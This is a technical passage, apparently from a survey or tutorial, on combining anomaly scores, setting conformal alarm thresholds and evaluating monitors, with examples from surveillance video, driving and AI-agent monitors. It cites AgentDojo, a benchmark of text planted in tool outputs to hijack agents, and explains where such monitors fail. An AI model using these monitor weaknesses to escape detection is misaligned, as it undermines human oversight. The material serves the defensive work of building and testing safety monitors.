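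To choose m, Hu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images with correct labels. They set a cutoff at the mean loss on these images plus one standard deviation, and dropped every training example whose loss was above it. When 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels were wrong, the method estimated m at 11,722, so it discarded at least 1,722 correctly labelled images, more than 4% of the 40,000 in the training set.

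Losing 4% of the good images does little harm on MNIST, which has thousands of examples of every digit. But a detector's training set may have only 50 examples of a new kind of attack among 50,000. Early in training, the detector is likely to score them as ordinary, which gives them some of the largest losses in the set. If the algorithm drops them, they stop influencing the parameters, so their losses stay high and the algorithm drops them again in the next round. Overall accuracy would hardly change, since they are only 0.1% of the data.

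In the worked batch, dropping the largest loss and training on the second largest gives w = 1 instead of 2. If the recorded angle of 5 is wrong and the true angle is 0, the loss on that image, measured against the true angle, falls from 4 to 1. If the image really shows a sharp bend and 5 is correct, its loss rises from 9 to 16.

As with extreme values in a risk report, someone has to check the largest losses before the algorithm discards them. If there are too many to read, the team can at least keep every example whose label someone has confirmed, and report the error separately for each rare type of harm. Hu and colleagues also found that error rises again when m is too large, so a cautious m is better even by their measure.

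### When only the whole video has a label

So far every training example had its own label, but labels are often coarser. For example, a surveillance video may be labelled as containing a crime, with no record of when it happens. Multiple-instance learning trains on such data by treating each video as a bag of segments. It assumes that a bag labelled anomalous contains at least one anomalous segment and that a bag labelled normal contains none. The training objective has to combine a video's segment scores before comparing them with the video's label, so the tail now lies among the segment scores of a single video.

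Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, used the maximum. They cut each video into 32 segments, trained on pairs of one anomalous and one normal video, and minimised

max(0, 1 − highest score in the anomalous video + highest score in the normal video),

plus two small terms that favour smooth scores over time and few high ones. The loss is zero once the anomalous video's highest score exceeds the normal video's by 1. The top segment of the normal video is useful because it is the likeliest false alarm.

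Sultani and colleagues also released UCF-Crime, a dataset of 1,900 videos with 13 kinds of event such as robbery, arson and road accidents. Researchers usually score detectors on it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random anomalous frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and their detector reached 75.41%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 1.9% of the normal test footage.

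Training on the maximum is unreliable at first because the scores are close to random. The top-scoring segment of an anomalous video may be ordinary, and the update then trains the model to score ordinary scenes highly. Even when the top segment is anomalous, the other anomalous segments in the video contribute nothing to the main loss.

Tian and colleagues trained on the top 3 of 32 segments, about 9% of the video. They ranked segments by the magnitude of their feature vectors (the numbers the network uses to represent each segment) instead of by their scores. Their method's AUC on UCF-Crime was 84.30%, compared with 77.92% for Sultani and colleagues' method on the same input features.

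The larger k accounts for only part of that gain. Tian and colleagues also added network layers that relate segments to each other over time. Adding only the top-k part to a simple baseline raised the AUC from 77.39% to 81.28%, but this part changed both k and the selection rule. A test on another dataset, ShanghaiTech, varied only k. The AUC rose as k increased, levelled off when k was near the number of abnormal segments, and then fell.

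Current systems are moving away from a fixed k. Li and Xiao (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, argue that results depend too heavily on k because anomalies vary so much in length. They weight each segment's score by the segment's similarity to a learned representation of the whole video. Because these weights aren't computed from the scores, raising a score with the weights held fixed can't lower the total, as it can with ordinary softmax weighting.

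Their AUC on UCF-Crime is 87.24%, with false alarms on 0.54% of normal frames. UR-DMU, which they cite as an example of top-k pooling, has an AUC of 86.97% and a false-alarm rate of 1.05%. The AUC gain is small, and the new system differs from UR-DMU in several other ways. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026) lists a higher AUC, 90.33%, for a system called π-VAD.

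An AUC in this range can also make a detector's alarms seem more reliable than they would be. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested a detector called FEAWAD on UCF-Crime and found an AUC of about 0.80 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.21. This means that roughly one flagged frame in five was anomalous, averaged over the possible thresholds.

### Top-k in training and top-k in the alarm

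These AUC figures all compare individual frames, so they don't measure how well the top-k average works as an alarm rule. Li and Xiao combine segment scores into one number per video only during training. On new video, their detector outputs a smoothed score for each segment. A team could choose the alarm rule separately from the training loss, for example by training a detector on the mean loss and raising alarms on the top-10 average, or by training with the top 3 and raising alarms on the maximum.

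Training on the maximum rewards a detector for giving one segment in each anomalous video a high score. A robbery that fills five segments may therefore get scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which have a maximum of 0.9 but a top-5 average of 0.42. Training on the top 5 would push all five scores up. In a video with only one anomalous segment, though, it would also push up the scores of four ordinary segments, and the detector would depend on the normal videos to bring the scores of such scenes back down.

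The value of k used in training doesn't carry over to the alarm either. When every video is split into 32 segments, the top 3 cover about 6 seconds of a one-minute clip and nearly 6 minutes of an hour-long recording. A camera that scores two-second segments produces 1,800 of them in an hour, and the top 3 cover 6 seconds. The team therefore has to choose k for the alarm separately, at the segment length it will use in operation.

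## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

A top-k average of 0.8 is a reason for an alarm only if ordinary items rarely score that high, so the threshold has to come from ordinary items. The usual procedure is split conformal calibration:

1. Collect m ordinary items that played no part in training the detector or choosing k. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute the summary of each one exactly as the monitor will in operation, with the same k and the same correction for length.
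3. Sort the m results from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold. Here ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new item's result is above the threshold.

With 199 ordinary documents and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score, which is also the tenth-highest. A new ordinary document is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false-alarm rate is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this rate. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores. Even a useless detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it catches only about 5% of the dangerous items.

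Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, express the same rule with p-values. An item's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration results at least as high as the item's) / (m + 1),

and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most ε. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration items. With 999, the threshold is the highest result in the set. With 998, the formula gives position 999, which doesn't exist, and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

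The 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, but the team has only one. With 999 items, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold is above 0.2%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε, a team needs m to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε). This comes to 59 items for a rate of 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this formula to monitors that read an agent's internal activations. One of the paper's four test settings had only 23 independent ordinary cases, too few even for a rate of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold there.

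### When new items differ from the calibration items

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that if the new item is ordinary, every ordering of it and the calibration items must be equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption, for example when a service gains new users or an agent gets new tools. Changes in session length also break it. A fixed-k average tends to rise with length, so sessions longer than those in the calibration set cause extra false alarms. A separate threshold for each length group fixes this, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each group needs its own 999 calibration items.

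The actual false-alarm rate can be far from the intended one. Gao reports that thresholds intended for a 10% rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in tool outputs can hijack an agent.

Checking a session repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, an ordinary session has a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm after 5 checks, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Calibrating on whole sessions solves this problem. The team records the highest value that the running summary reaches at any check in each ordinary session, and uses these peaks as the calibration results. With a fixed k, the running top-k average can't fall after the first k scores. If the monitor waits until then to start checking, the peak is the final value,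 and the monitor can check after every action without raising the false-alarm rate per session.

A team can also monitor the p-values for drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product, called a conformal martingale, that starts at 1. One version multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new item. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by 125. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. That bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which is only approximately true when all of them come from one fixed calibration set. A high value also doesn't distinguish a new group of harmless users from a wave of attacks.

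The calibration set can also change over time. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) gives each past score a weight and keeps adjusting the weights so that recent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should when nothing is wrong. The false-alarm rate is then at most ε plus a penalty, which is small if the heavily weighted past scores are nearly exchangeable with the new one. On seven collections of time series, using the Chronos forecasting model, the average false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed calibration set, and the calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.038.

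This is modest evidence, because the false-positive rates varied by more than 10 percentage points between datasets and the researchers picked each method's threshold with hindsight. I would also hesitate to use the method against attackers. Martinez Gil and colleagues note that it quickly adapts to a new anomalous pattern and so produces fewer alarms. That is useful when a factory sensor has moved to a new operating mode, but the method would also come to treat a long attack as normal.

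*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses labelled examples to set two thresholds for infrared images of solar receivers. Images above the upper threshold are classed as anomalous, those below the lower one as normal, and an expert decides the rest. The procedure tests many pairs of thresholds and keeps those it can show, with 90% confidence, to have a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The rate stayed within this limit in five months of data from one plant and six months from another. This is encouraging because images taken a few minutes apart are not independent, but a 10% limit is far too loose for most safety monitors.

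### Ten severe cases in a million sessions

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 10 are severe. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each takes about 84 hours.

In general, if a share π of items is severe, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

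πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The same monitor looks excellent on a balanced test set:

| Share of severe sessions | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 47.4% |
| 0.001% (10 in a million) | 0.9% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) states that the field still has no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

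Evaluations of AI monitors mostly avoid the problem by using test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their detectors ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. When they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

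For half of the alarms in the million sessions to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, and a conformal threshold at that rate needs about 111,000 calibration items. Controlling the share of false alarms directly also requires a large calibration set. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, flags the j items with the smallest p-values, where j is the largest number for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jq/N, N is the number of items, and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. To flag ten items in a million with q = 10%, all ten need p-values of at most one in a million, so the calibration set needs at least 999,999 items.

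Adding a second stage usually takes fewer resources. If a slower monitor rescores the 1,009 flagged sessions and dismisses 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones, the reviewers receive about ten false alarms and eight true ones. The second monitor has to achieve those rates on the flagged sessions, which are harder to tell apart than sessions in general.

### Unusual and severe

A p-value of 0.001 means that roughly one ordinary item in a thousand looks at least as unusual. It doesn't mean a 99.9% chance of danger or measure how much harm would follow. A harmless request for a sonnet in Old Norse may get an extreme anomaly score, while an agent that deletes a customer database with the same command it uses every day on temporary files may get a low one.

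Severity therefore requires its own labels or cost estimates. Suppose one in 200 alarms of one kind involves a $1 million loss, and one in five alarms of another kind involves a $1,000 loss. The expected loss per alarm is $5,000 for the first kind and $200 for the second, so reviewers should start with the first kind even if the second has higher anomaly scores.

To get such estimates, people have to rate the harm in a sample of alarms and in a sample of items that raised no alarm. The second sample is needed to find what the monitor misses, but drawing it purely at random is of little use when harm is rare. If a million sessions contain one missed case, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. The team can instead sample more heavily from items just below the threshold and from actions that could do great harm, whatever their score, and then correct for the unequal sampling.

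### Keeping the harm below a limit

Once a team has harm ratings, it can choose the threshold to limit harm instead of false alarms. Anastasios Angelopoulos and his co-authors introduced a general method for this in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Suppose a monitor stops every session with a score above λ and lets the rest through. For a calibration session i, let Lᵢ(λ) be its harm if it gets through and 0 if the monitor stops it. Raising λ can only let more harm through. If no session can do more harm than B, the method takes the highest λ for which

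(B + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ H,

where H is the limit. The expected harm of the next session is then at most H, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration sessions. The extra B stands in for the next session, as if it did the worst possible harm. With 99 sessions, B = 1 and H = 0.2, the total harm that gets through in the calibration set can be at most 19.

The condition that harm only rises with λ is essential. *Conformal Risk Control* gives examples where the condition fails and the expected harm comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit is set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a weaker one, that the chosen threshold be stable when the calibration data change slightly.

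A limit on mean harm still allows a few disasters among many harmless sessions. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend the method to CVaR with the minimisation formula from the section on computing the tail average. That formula gives an upper bound on CVaR for any trial boundary t, so they replace each harm L by

t + max(L − t, 0)/α

and apply the original rule, with B transformed in the same way. The team must fix t without looking at the calibration data. With α = 0.1 and t = 0, each harm is simply multiplied by ten. In the example with 99 sessions and H = 0.2, the total harm that gets through can now be at most 1 instead of 19. The method also needs at least 1/(αH) − 1 calibration sessions when B = 1, which is 49 here but 999 for α = 0.01 and H = 0.1.

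Yeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated battery operator that trades electricity. They set limits of 2, 5 and 10 on the average of the worst 10% of losses, and the average results were 1.6, 3.9 and 7.0. The limits held, but the method was somewhat more cautious than the guarantee required.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) control tail risk in chatbot responses. They treat human ratings of harm as the truth but assume that only a cheaper machine score is available in operation. The system generates responses to a prompt until one has a machine score below a cutoff λ. During calibration, a prompt's harm at a given λ is the worst human rating among all its responses with machine scores below λ. The procedure raises λ as far as it can while keeping an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of this harm at or below the limit.

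The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the CVaR of human-rated harm across prompts is at most the limit. It holds even if the machine scores agree poorly with the human ratings. The tail here is taken over prompts in a deployment, so the guarantee does not ensure that any single response is safe. Chen and colleagues compare three confidence bounds. The bound based on the normal approximation is valid only for large samples, while those based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and Berk–Jones statistics hold for any sample size but are more conservative.

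The experiment used 10,000 prompts. LLaMA 2 7B generated 40 responses to each, and the experiment kept at most 32 varied responses of reasonable quality per prompt. It used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. The tail was the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts, the limits ran from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence level was 95%. All three bounds kept the measured CVaR within the limit. The normal approximation came closest to the limit and needed the fewest attempts per accepted response. The number of attempts also fell as the rank correlation between the two kinds of rating rose from 0.57 to 0.68 and 0.78, so a poor machine score increases computation but does not reduce safety.

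A toxicity classifier called Detoxify supplied the "human" ratings in this experiment, and the machine scores came from a copy of it retrained on biased data. With real raters, calibration on 6,000 prompts could have taken up to 192,000 ratings. The result supports the statistics, but people disagree with one another and change their minds in ways a classifier doesn't.

The 2025 guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues drop this assumption by adjusting the cutoff after every response. After T rounds, the CVaR of the harm that occurred is at most H + C/√T for a constant C, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. They tested this on Llama 3.2-3B with a limit of 0.1 on the average of the worst 15%. The CVaR stayed close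 to the limit even as responses became more toxic over time. A fixed cutoff calibrated by the 2025 method on the first 1,000 samples was far too strict and kept the CVaR well below the limit.

However, the constant is so large that, with the paper's settings, the guarantee still allows an excess of about 0.1 over the limit after 25,000 rounds, although the observed excess was much smaller. The method also needs a true harm rating after each round, which few services could obtain quickly enough.

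### Testing the alarm rule

Many papers evaluate detectors by AUROC, a ranking measure that the video studies call AUC. It averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A detector that places half of the dangerous items above every ordinary one and scores the other half at random has an AUROC of 0.75 and catches 50% of dangerous items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A second detector that places every dangerous item above 90% of the ordinary ones but below the remaining 10% has a higher AUROC, 0.90, but catches no dangerous items at that false-alarm rate.

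Gao found a real case almost this extreme. On AgentDojo, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 dangerous cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% at that threshold. A test's main result should therefore be the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the service can tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which is better than reporting AUROC alone. But even at 1%, a service with a million sessions would get 10,000 false alarms.

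The team should test the false-alarm rate on ordinary items that were not used to set the threshold. If none of 3,000 such items causes an alarm, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Some of these ordinary items should resemble attacks, and the team should report the rate separately for short and long items. An overall rate of 0.1% could mean 0.01% on the shortest 90% of items and 0.91% on the longest 10%.

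Detection rates need to be broken down by severity. If nine cases each cause 1 unit of harm and a tenth case causes 100, a monitor that misses only the tenth case detects 90% of cases but prevents about 8% of the harm. A test can also report the CVaR of the undetected harm and the harm from the worst single miss.

Test sets usually contain so few severe cases that the uncertainty in a monitor's detection rate matters more than the estimate. If a monitor catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Even Gao's result of 0 out of 38 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of severe cases, a team needs to test it on 29 independent cases with no misses. Ten rewordings of one attack don't count as ten independent cases, so bootstrap intervals should resample whole families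 of attacks.

These intervals account only for sampling error on attacks like those in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, and tested them on AgentDojo, where their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of the detectors had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. A confidence interval computed on either benchmark alone would not have revealed this problem, so at least one test set should come from a source that the developers did not use for training or calibration.

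## Flagging dangerous driving situations

A few seconds of traffic produce many scores, one for each vehicle at each moment, and a near miss may last for only a small part of that time. Driving is therefore a natural setting for comparing the mean, top-k average and maximum of these scores. Recorded traffic contains very few accidents, so researchers have to judge a detector by substitutes, such as how close the cars came to each other, or let a driving model crash in a simulator.

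### Prediction errors on a freeway

Lyu and colleagues compared four summaries on NGSIM, a public dataset that gives vehicle positions ten times a second on 640 metres of the US 101 freeway. They cut the recordings into 28,982 scenes of five seconds, each with one central vehicle and up to six neighbours. The detector assumes that ordinary driving is easy to predict:

1. A neural network reads the first 2.5 seconds of a scene and predicts every vehicle's position and speed for the next 25 time steps.
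2. The error for one vehicle at one step is its position error in metres plus half its speed error in metres per second. A full scene has 7 × 25 = 175 errors.
3. A summary turns these errors into one number. The candidates are the mean, the 95th percentile (roughly the ninth-highest of 175 errors), the top-k average and the maximum. The paper does not give k.
4. An Isolation Forest flags a chosen share of the scenes. This algorithm splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each scene from the rest. Unusual scenes need fewer splits.

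With only one number per scene, sorting the scenes by that number would probably give much the same ranking as the forest.

Since the data have no accident labels, Lyu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the anomaly scores and five physical signs of danger. One is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. A short time-to-collision or a small gap is dangerous, so a good detector's scores should correlate negatively with those two signs and positively with the other three.

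| Sign of danger | Maximum | Top-k average | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | **−0.235** | −0.211 | −0.108 | −0.085 |
| Minimum gap to the vehicle ahead or behind | **−0.162** | −0.156 | −0.137 | −0.120 |
| Harsh closing ratio | **0.312** | 0.256 | 0.290 | 0.088 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.298 | 0.281 | **0.304** | 0.194 |
| Lateral excursion (sideways movement) | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.128 | **0.156** |

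The mean does worst on every sign except sideways movement, which fits the dilution argument. The maximum, which Lyu and colleagues chose, beats the top-k average on all five signs, though often by very little. All the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.235, for example, means that the anomaly ranking accounts for about 5.5% of the variation in the time-to-collision ranking. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and a single braking vehicle can appear in several scenes, so the small gaps between the maximum and the top-k average may not recur in other data.

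Lyu and colleagues take the result as a sign that dangerous events are short, large spikes in prediction error, but there are other possible reasons for it. Minimum time-to-collision is the worst value in the scene, which favours a summary that also picks out the worst value. Errors also persist, because a car that leaves its predicted path usually stays off it for the next few steps. Averaging the highest errors therefore removes little noise, and noise reduction was the top-k average's only advantage in the earlier burst example.

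The maximum is also the summary most sensitive to tracking errors. Lyu and colleagues discarded scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 metres between frames, but at ten frames a second this allows speeds of up to 100 metres per second. A false jump of five metres would pass this filter and could set the maximum for its scene.

### The cutoff and the flagged scenes

To test stability, Lyu and colleagues set the forest to flag 10%, 15% and 20% of scenes and compared the resulting rankings. For all four summaries, the rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall rank correlation between 0.97 and 0.99. We can learn very little from this about which summary is better. In scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a standard implementation, the share to flag changes only the threshold, not the scores. The rankings should therefore be identical, and the small differences probably come from the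 forest's random splits. A more useful test would be to retrain the predictor on different vehicles, or move to another road, and check which summary still picks out the same scenes.

The evidence for the detector is better than the weak correlations suggest. With the maximum and a 15% share, it flagged 2,832 scenes. A simple rule, time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds, flagged 3,507 scenes, including 1,932 (68%) of the detector's. If 2,832 is 15% of the total, the comparison covered about 18,900 scenes, and the rule flagged only about 10% of those the detector did not.

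A rank correlation can be low despite this because it gives the order of thousands of ordinary scenes as much weight as the order of the top-ranked ones, while an alarm depends only on the top-ranked ones. The natural way to compare the summaries would be to count how many of the scenes each one flags have a low time-to-collision. Lyu and colleagues report this overlap only for the maximum, so their strongest evidence doesn't show whether the maximum or the top-k average is better.

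The comparison used 18,900 scenes, but the validation and test sets together hold only about 8,700, so the predictor had probably trained on more than half of the scenes in the comparison. Errors tend to be smaller on scenes used in training, including the unusual ones.

The detector also flagged 388 scenes that both the time-to-collision rule and a second Isolation Forest, which used four physical measurements, had missed. The paper illustrates one of them, in which the car in front drifted sideways and the car behind braked abruptly, but time-to-collision stayed above the limit. Nobody rated the other 387, so they could be subtle dangers or harmless surprises, such as a quick lane change into empty road. The detector could also miss a driver who tailgates at a steady speed, because that behavior is easy to predict.

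### Risk signals inside a driving model

A simulator can supply the missing labels. Liang and colleagues had three driving models (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD) drive the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark and recorded when the models crashed, ran a red light or stop sign, or left the route. They labeled a frame dangerous if one of these failures happened within the next two seconds. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

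Their monitor, SRP, is a linear probe. It gives a risk score to each internal vector that the driving model computes for each road user, for the car's own motion and for map elements such as lanes. The scores for an item all come from a single moment and correspond to elements of the scene rather than successive time steps. Liang and colleagues combined them with log-mean-exp, the smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum described earlier. They rejected the plain average because a scene may contain many elements but only a few strong risk signals, such as one car on a conflicting path.

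Of the three existing monitors they adapted, temporal consistency had the highest AUC. It measures how much the car's recent plans and controls change. The table gives both monitors' AUC and area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) on the test routes.

| Driving model | AUC, SRP | AUC, temporal consistency | PR-AUC, SRP | PR-AUC, temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.261 | 0.127 |
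| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.339 | 0.167 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.320 | 0.131 |

Part of this lead comes from training on labelled failures. Liang and colleagues raised the PR-AUC of the temporal-consistency features on DriveTransformer from 0.127 to 0.231 by training a logistic regression on them.

Better ranking of frames did not always produce better alarms. With thresholds fixed in advance on the validation routes, temporal consistency warned before 60.1% of DriveTransformer's failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, while SRP warned before 43.7% with a rate of 5.2%. On UniAD and VAD, SRP warned before 76.5% and 81.2% of failures, more than any other monitor. These false-alarm rates are far too high for a real car, because at the simulator's rate of 20 checks a second, 5% means an average of one falsely flagged frame per second.

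Liang and colleagues also retrained the probe on DriveTransformer with different pooling rules. Log-mean-exp did better than both the mean and the maximum. Compared with the mean, it raised PR-AUC from 0.251 to 0.261 and the average warning time, counting missed failures as zero, from 0.664 to 0.701 seconds. That 0.037-second gain is less than one simulator step. Adding training labels for the type of failure improved both measures nearly four times as much, raising PR-AUC from 0.224 to 0.261 and the warning time from 0.561 to 0.701 seconds.

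So dilution did only modest damage here. One likely reason is that the risk scores have no upper limit, so under mean pooling the probe could learn to give a dangerous element a score high enough to raise the whole average. A detector with fixed scores can't compensate this way.

The experiment didn't include a top-k average. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) compares it with the maximum for training a path planner. Using the top-k average instead of the maximum cut the collision rate from 0.13% to 0.07% with one definition of an unsafe path but raised it from 0.08% to 0.13% with another.

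### Ranking planned paths by their worst futures

A planner choosing a car's path needs to account for how badly each option could turn out. Here the tail is the worst of the possible outcomes of one action, as in the earlier example of an agent about to run a risky command. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of this tail to an existing planner called DrivoR. It keeps DrivoR's cameras, network and method of proposing paths, and changes only how the planner chooses among 64 candidates.

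For each candidate path, RiSE-Drive predicts how things would go under four traffic conditions and then estimates M = 10 quantiles of the outcome, q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ q₁₀. Higher outcomes are better, so the tail is at the low end:

tail = (q₁ + … + qₖ) / k, with k = ⌈αM⌉.

With α = 0.2, k is exactly 2. With α = 0.25 it would round up to 3, so the tail would cover 30% of the quantiles and look slightly milder than it should. The planner picks the path with the highest value of

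J = μ − 0.5 × (μ − tail) − 0.1 × σ,

where μ is the mean of the ten quantiles and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes across the four traffic conditions. Without the last term, J is half the mean plus half the tail average.

Suppose one path has ten quantiles of 0.8, and another has one of 0.1, one of 0.3 and eight of 1. The second path has the better mean, 0.84, but its tail average is only 0.2. Its J is therefore 0.52 even before the σ penalty, compared with 0.8 for the first path.

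Zhao and colleagues report higher overall scores than DrivoR on three benchmarks. The scores combine measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM-v2, hard cases | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM | 35.7 | 39.5 |

On NAVSIM-v1, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5 and the score for progress fell from 89.1 to 88.7, so the new planner is slightly more cautious. In HUGSIM, a simulator in which the car's actions change what it sees next, the gain was largest on the extreme cases, from 32.5 to 39.2.

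Little of this improvement can be traced to the tail term. Zhao and colleagues started from a simplified version of DrivoR and added the parts of their method in steps. They added the tail term and the σ penalty together in the last step, so no experiment isolates the tail term. That step raised the NAVSIM-v1 score from 93.9 to 94.2, or 0.3 of the 2.3 points gained over the simplified version, and the NAVSIM-v2 score from 50.6 to 51.3, or 0.7 of the 5.7 points gained. The rest came from earlier steps, such as predicting how each path would play out and estimating a range of outcomes instead of one. The ablation gives a single figure per version, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.3 could be chance.

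### Tails with one member

The four traffic conditions also limit what the tail can contain. Zhao and colleagues built them from measurements in the training data of how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how fast a vehicle in the next lane moves towards the car. Each measurement is either low or high, and the four combinations have equal weight. Each combination therefore makes up 25% of the distribution, so the worst 20% that the network learns from comes entirely from the worst of the four. "High" braking is a typical value from the harder-braking half of the data, roughly the 75th percentile, so the tail describes a common awkward traffic situation and doesn't include an emergency stop.

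*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its planner's safety cost as CVaR, but here too the tail contains only one sample. The planner samples ten possible futures and penalises the worst ⌈10 × 0.1⌉ = 1 of them at each time step. If a dangerous future has a probability of 1%, ten samples include it only about 10% of the time. On recorded traffic from Waymo, the planner's collision rate was 0.96%, against 3.71% for the best competing method, but the experiments include no version without the tail term. With 20 futures, the planner penalised the worst two and the collision rate was 1.30%, but that run changed both the number of futures and the size of the tail, so it can't show which of them mattered.

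Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, argue for averaging several bad futures rather than using only the worst, because a single extreme or badly simulated future can make a robot brake, hesitate or take long detours even when most futures are safe. They didn't test the worst-case rule, but they compared the tail average with the mean on a simulated robot passing through bottlenecks among moving obstacles. Over 60 runs, the planner that used the mean collided once and the planner that used the tail average never did. Removing a separate safety filter, which checks each command just before the robot carries it out, had a much larger effect, with the tail planner colliding in 47% of runs.

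A planner can also use the tail to decide when to trust a path. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) predict the clearance a chosen path will leave around the car. They use 150 recorded driving sessions to find how much such predictions tend to overstate it, and subtract that amount as a correction. They certify a path if the corrected clearance is zero or more. With a single predicted future, the correction for 90% reliability was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of paths in 150 other sessions were certified. With the average of the worst 10% of sampled futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the certified share rose to 87.3%.

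The tail average needs less correction because it is already pessimistic. The benefit was largest in Singapore, where a few very optimistic predictions raised the single-future correction to 2.70 metres, compared with 0.02 metres for the tail average. The number of certified paths that turned out to overlap another road user rose from one to three in 150, still well within the 10% limit. But Chang and Ahmed compared the tail average with a single predicted future rather than the mean of the same samples, so some of the benefit may come from considering more than one future. Averaging the worst 30% instead of the worst 10% gave the same correction and share of certificates.

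## Flagging harmful or anomalous passages in language-model text

A text monitor usually scores tokens, so it has far more scores to combine than a driving monitor does. A traffic scene on the US 101 freeway had at most 175 prediction errors to combine, while a single chatbot prompt can run to a million tokens.

### Where token scores come from

The simplest token score is surprisal. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the surprisal of the token that actually follows is

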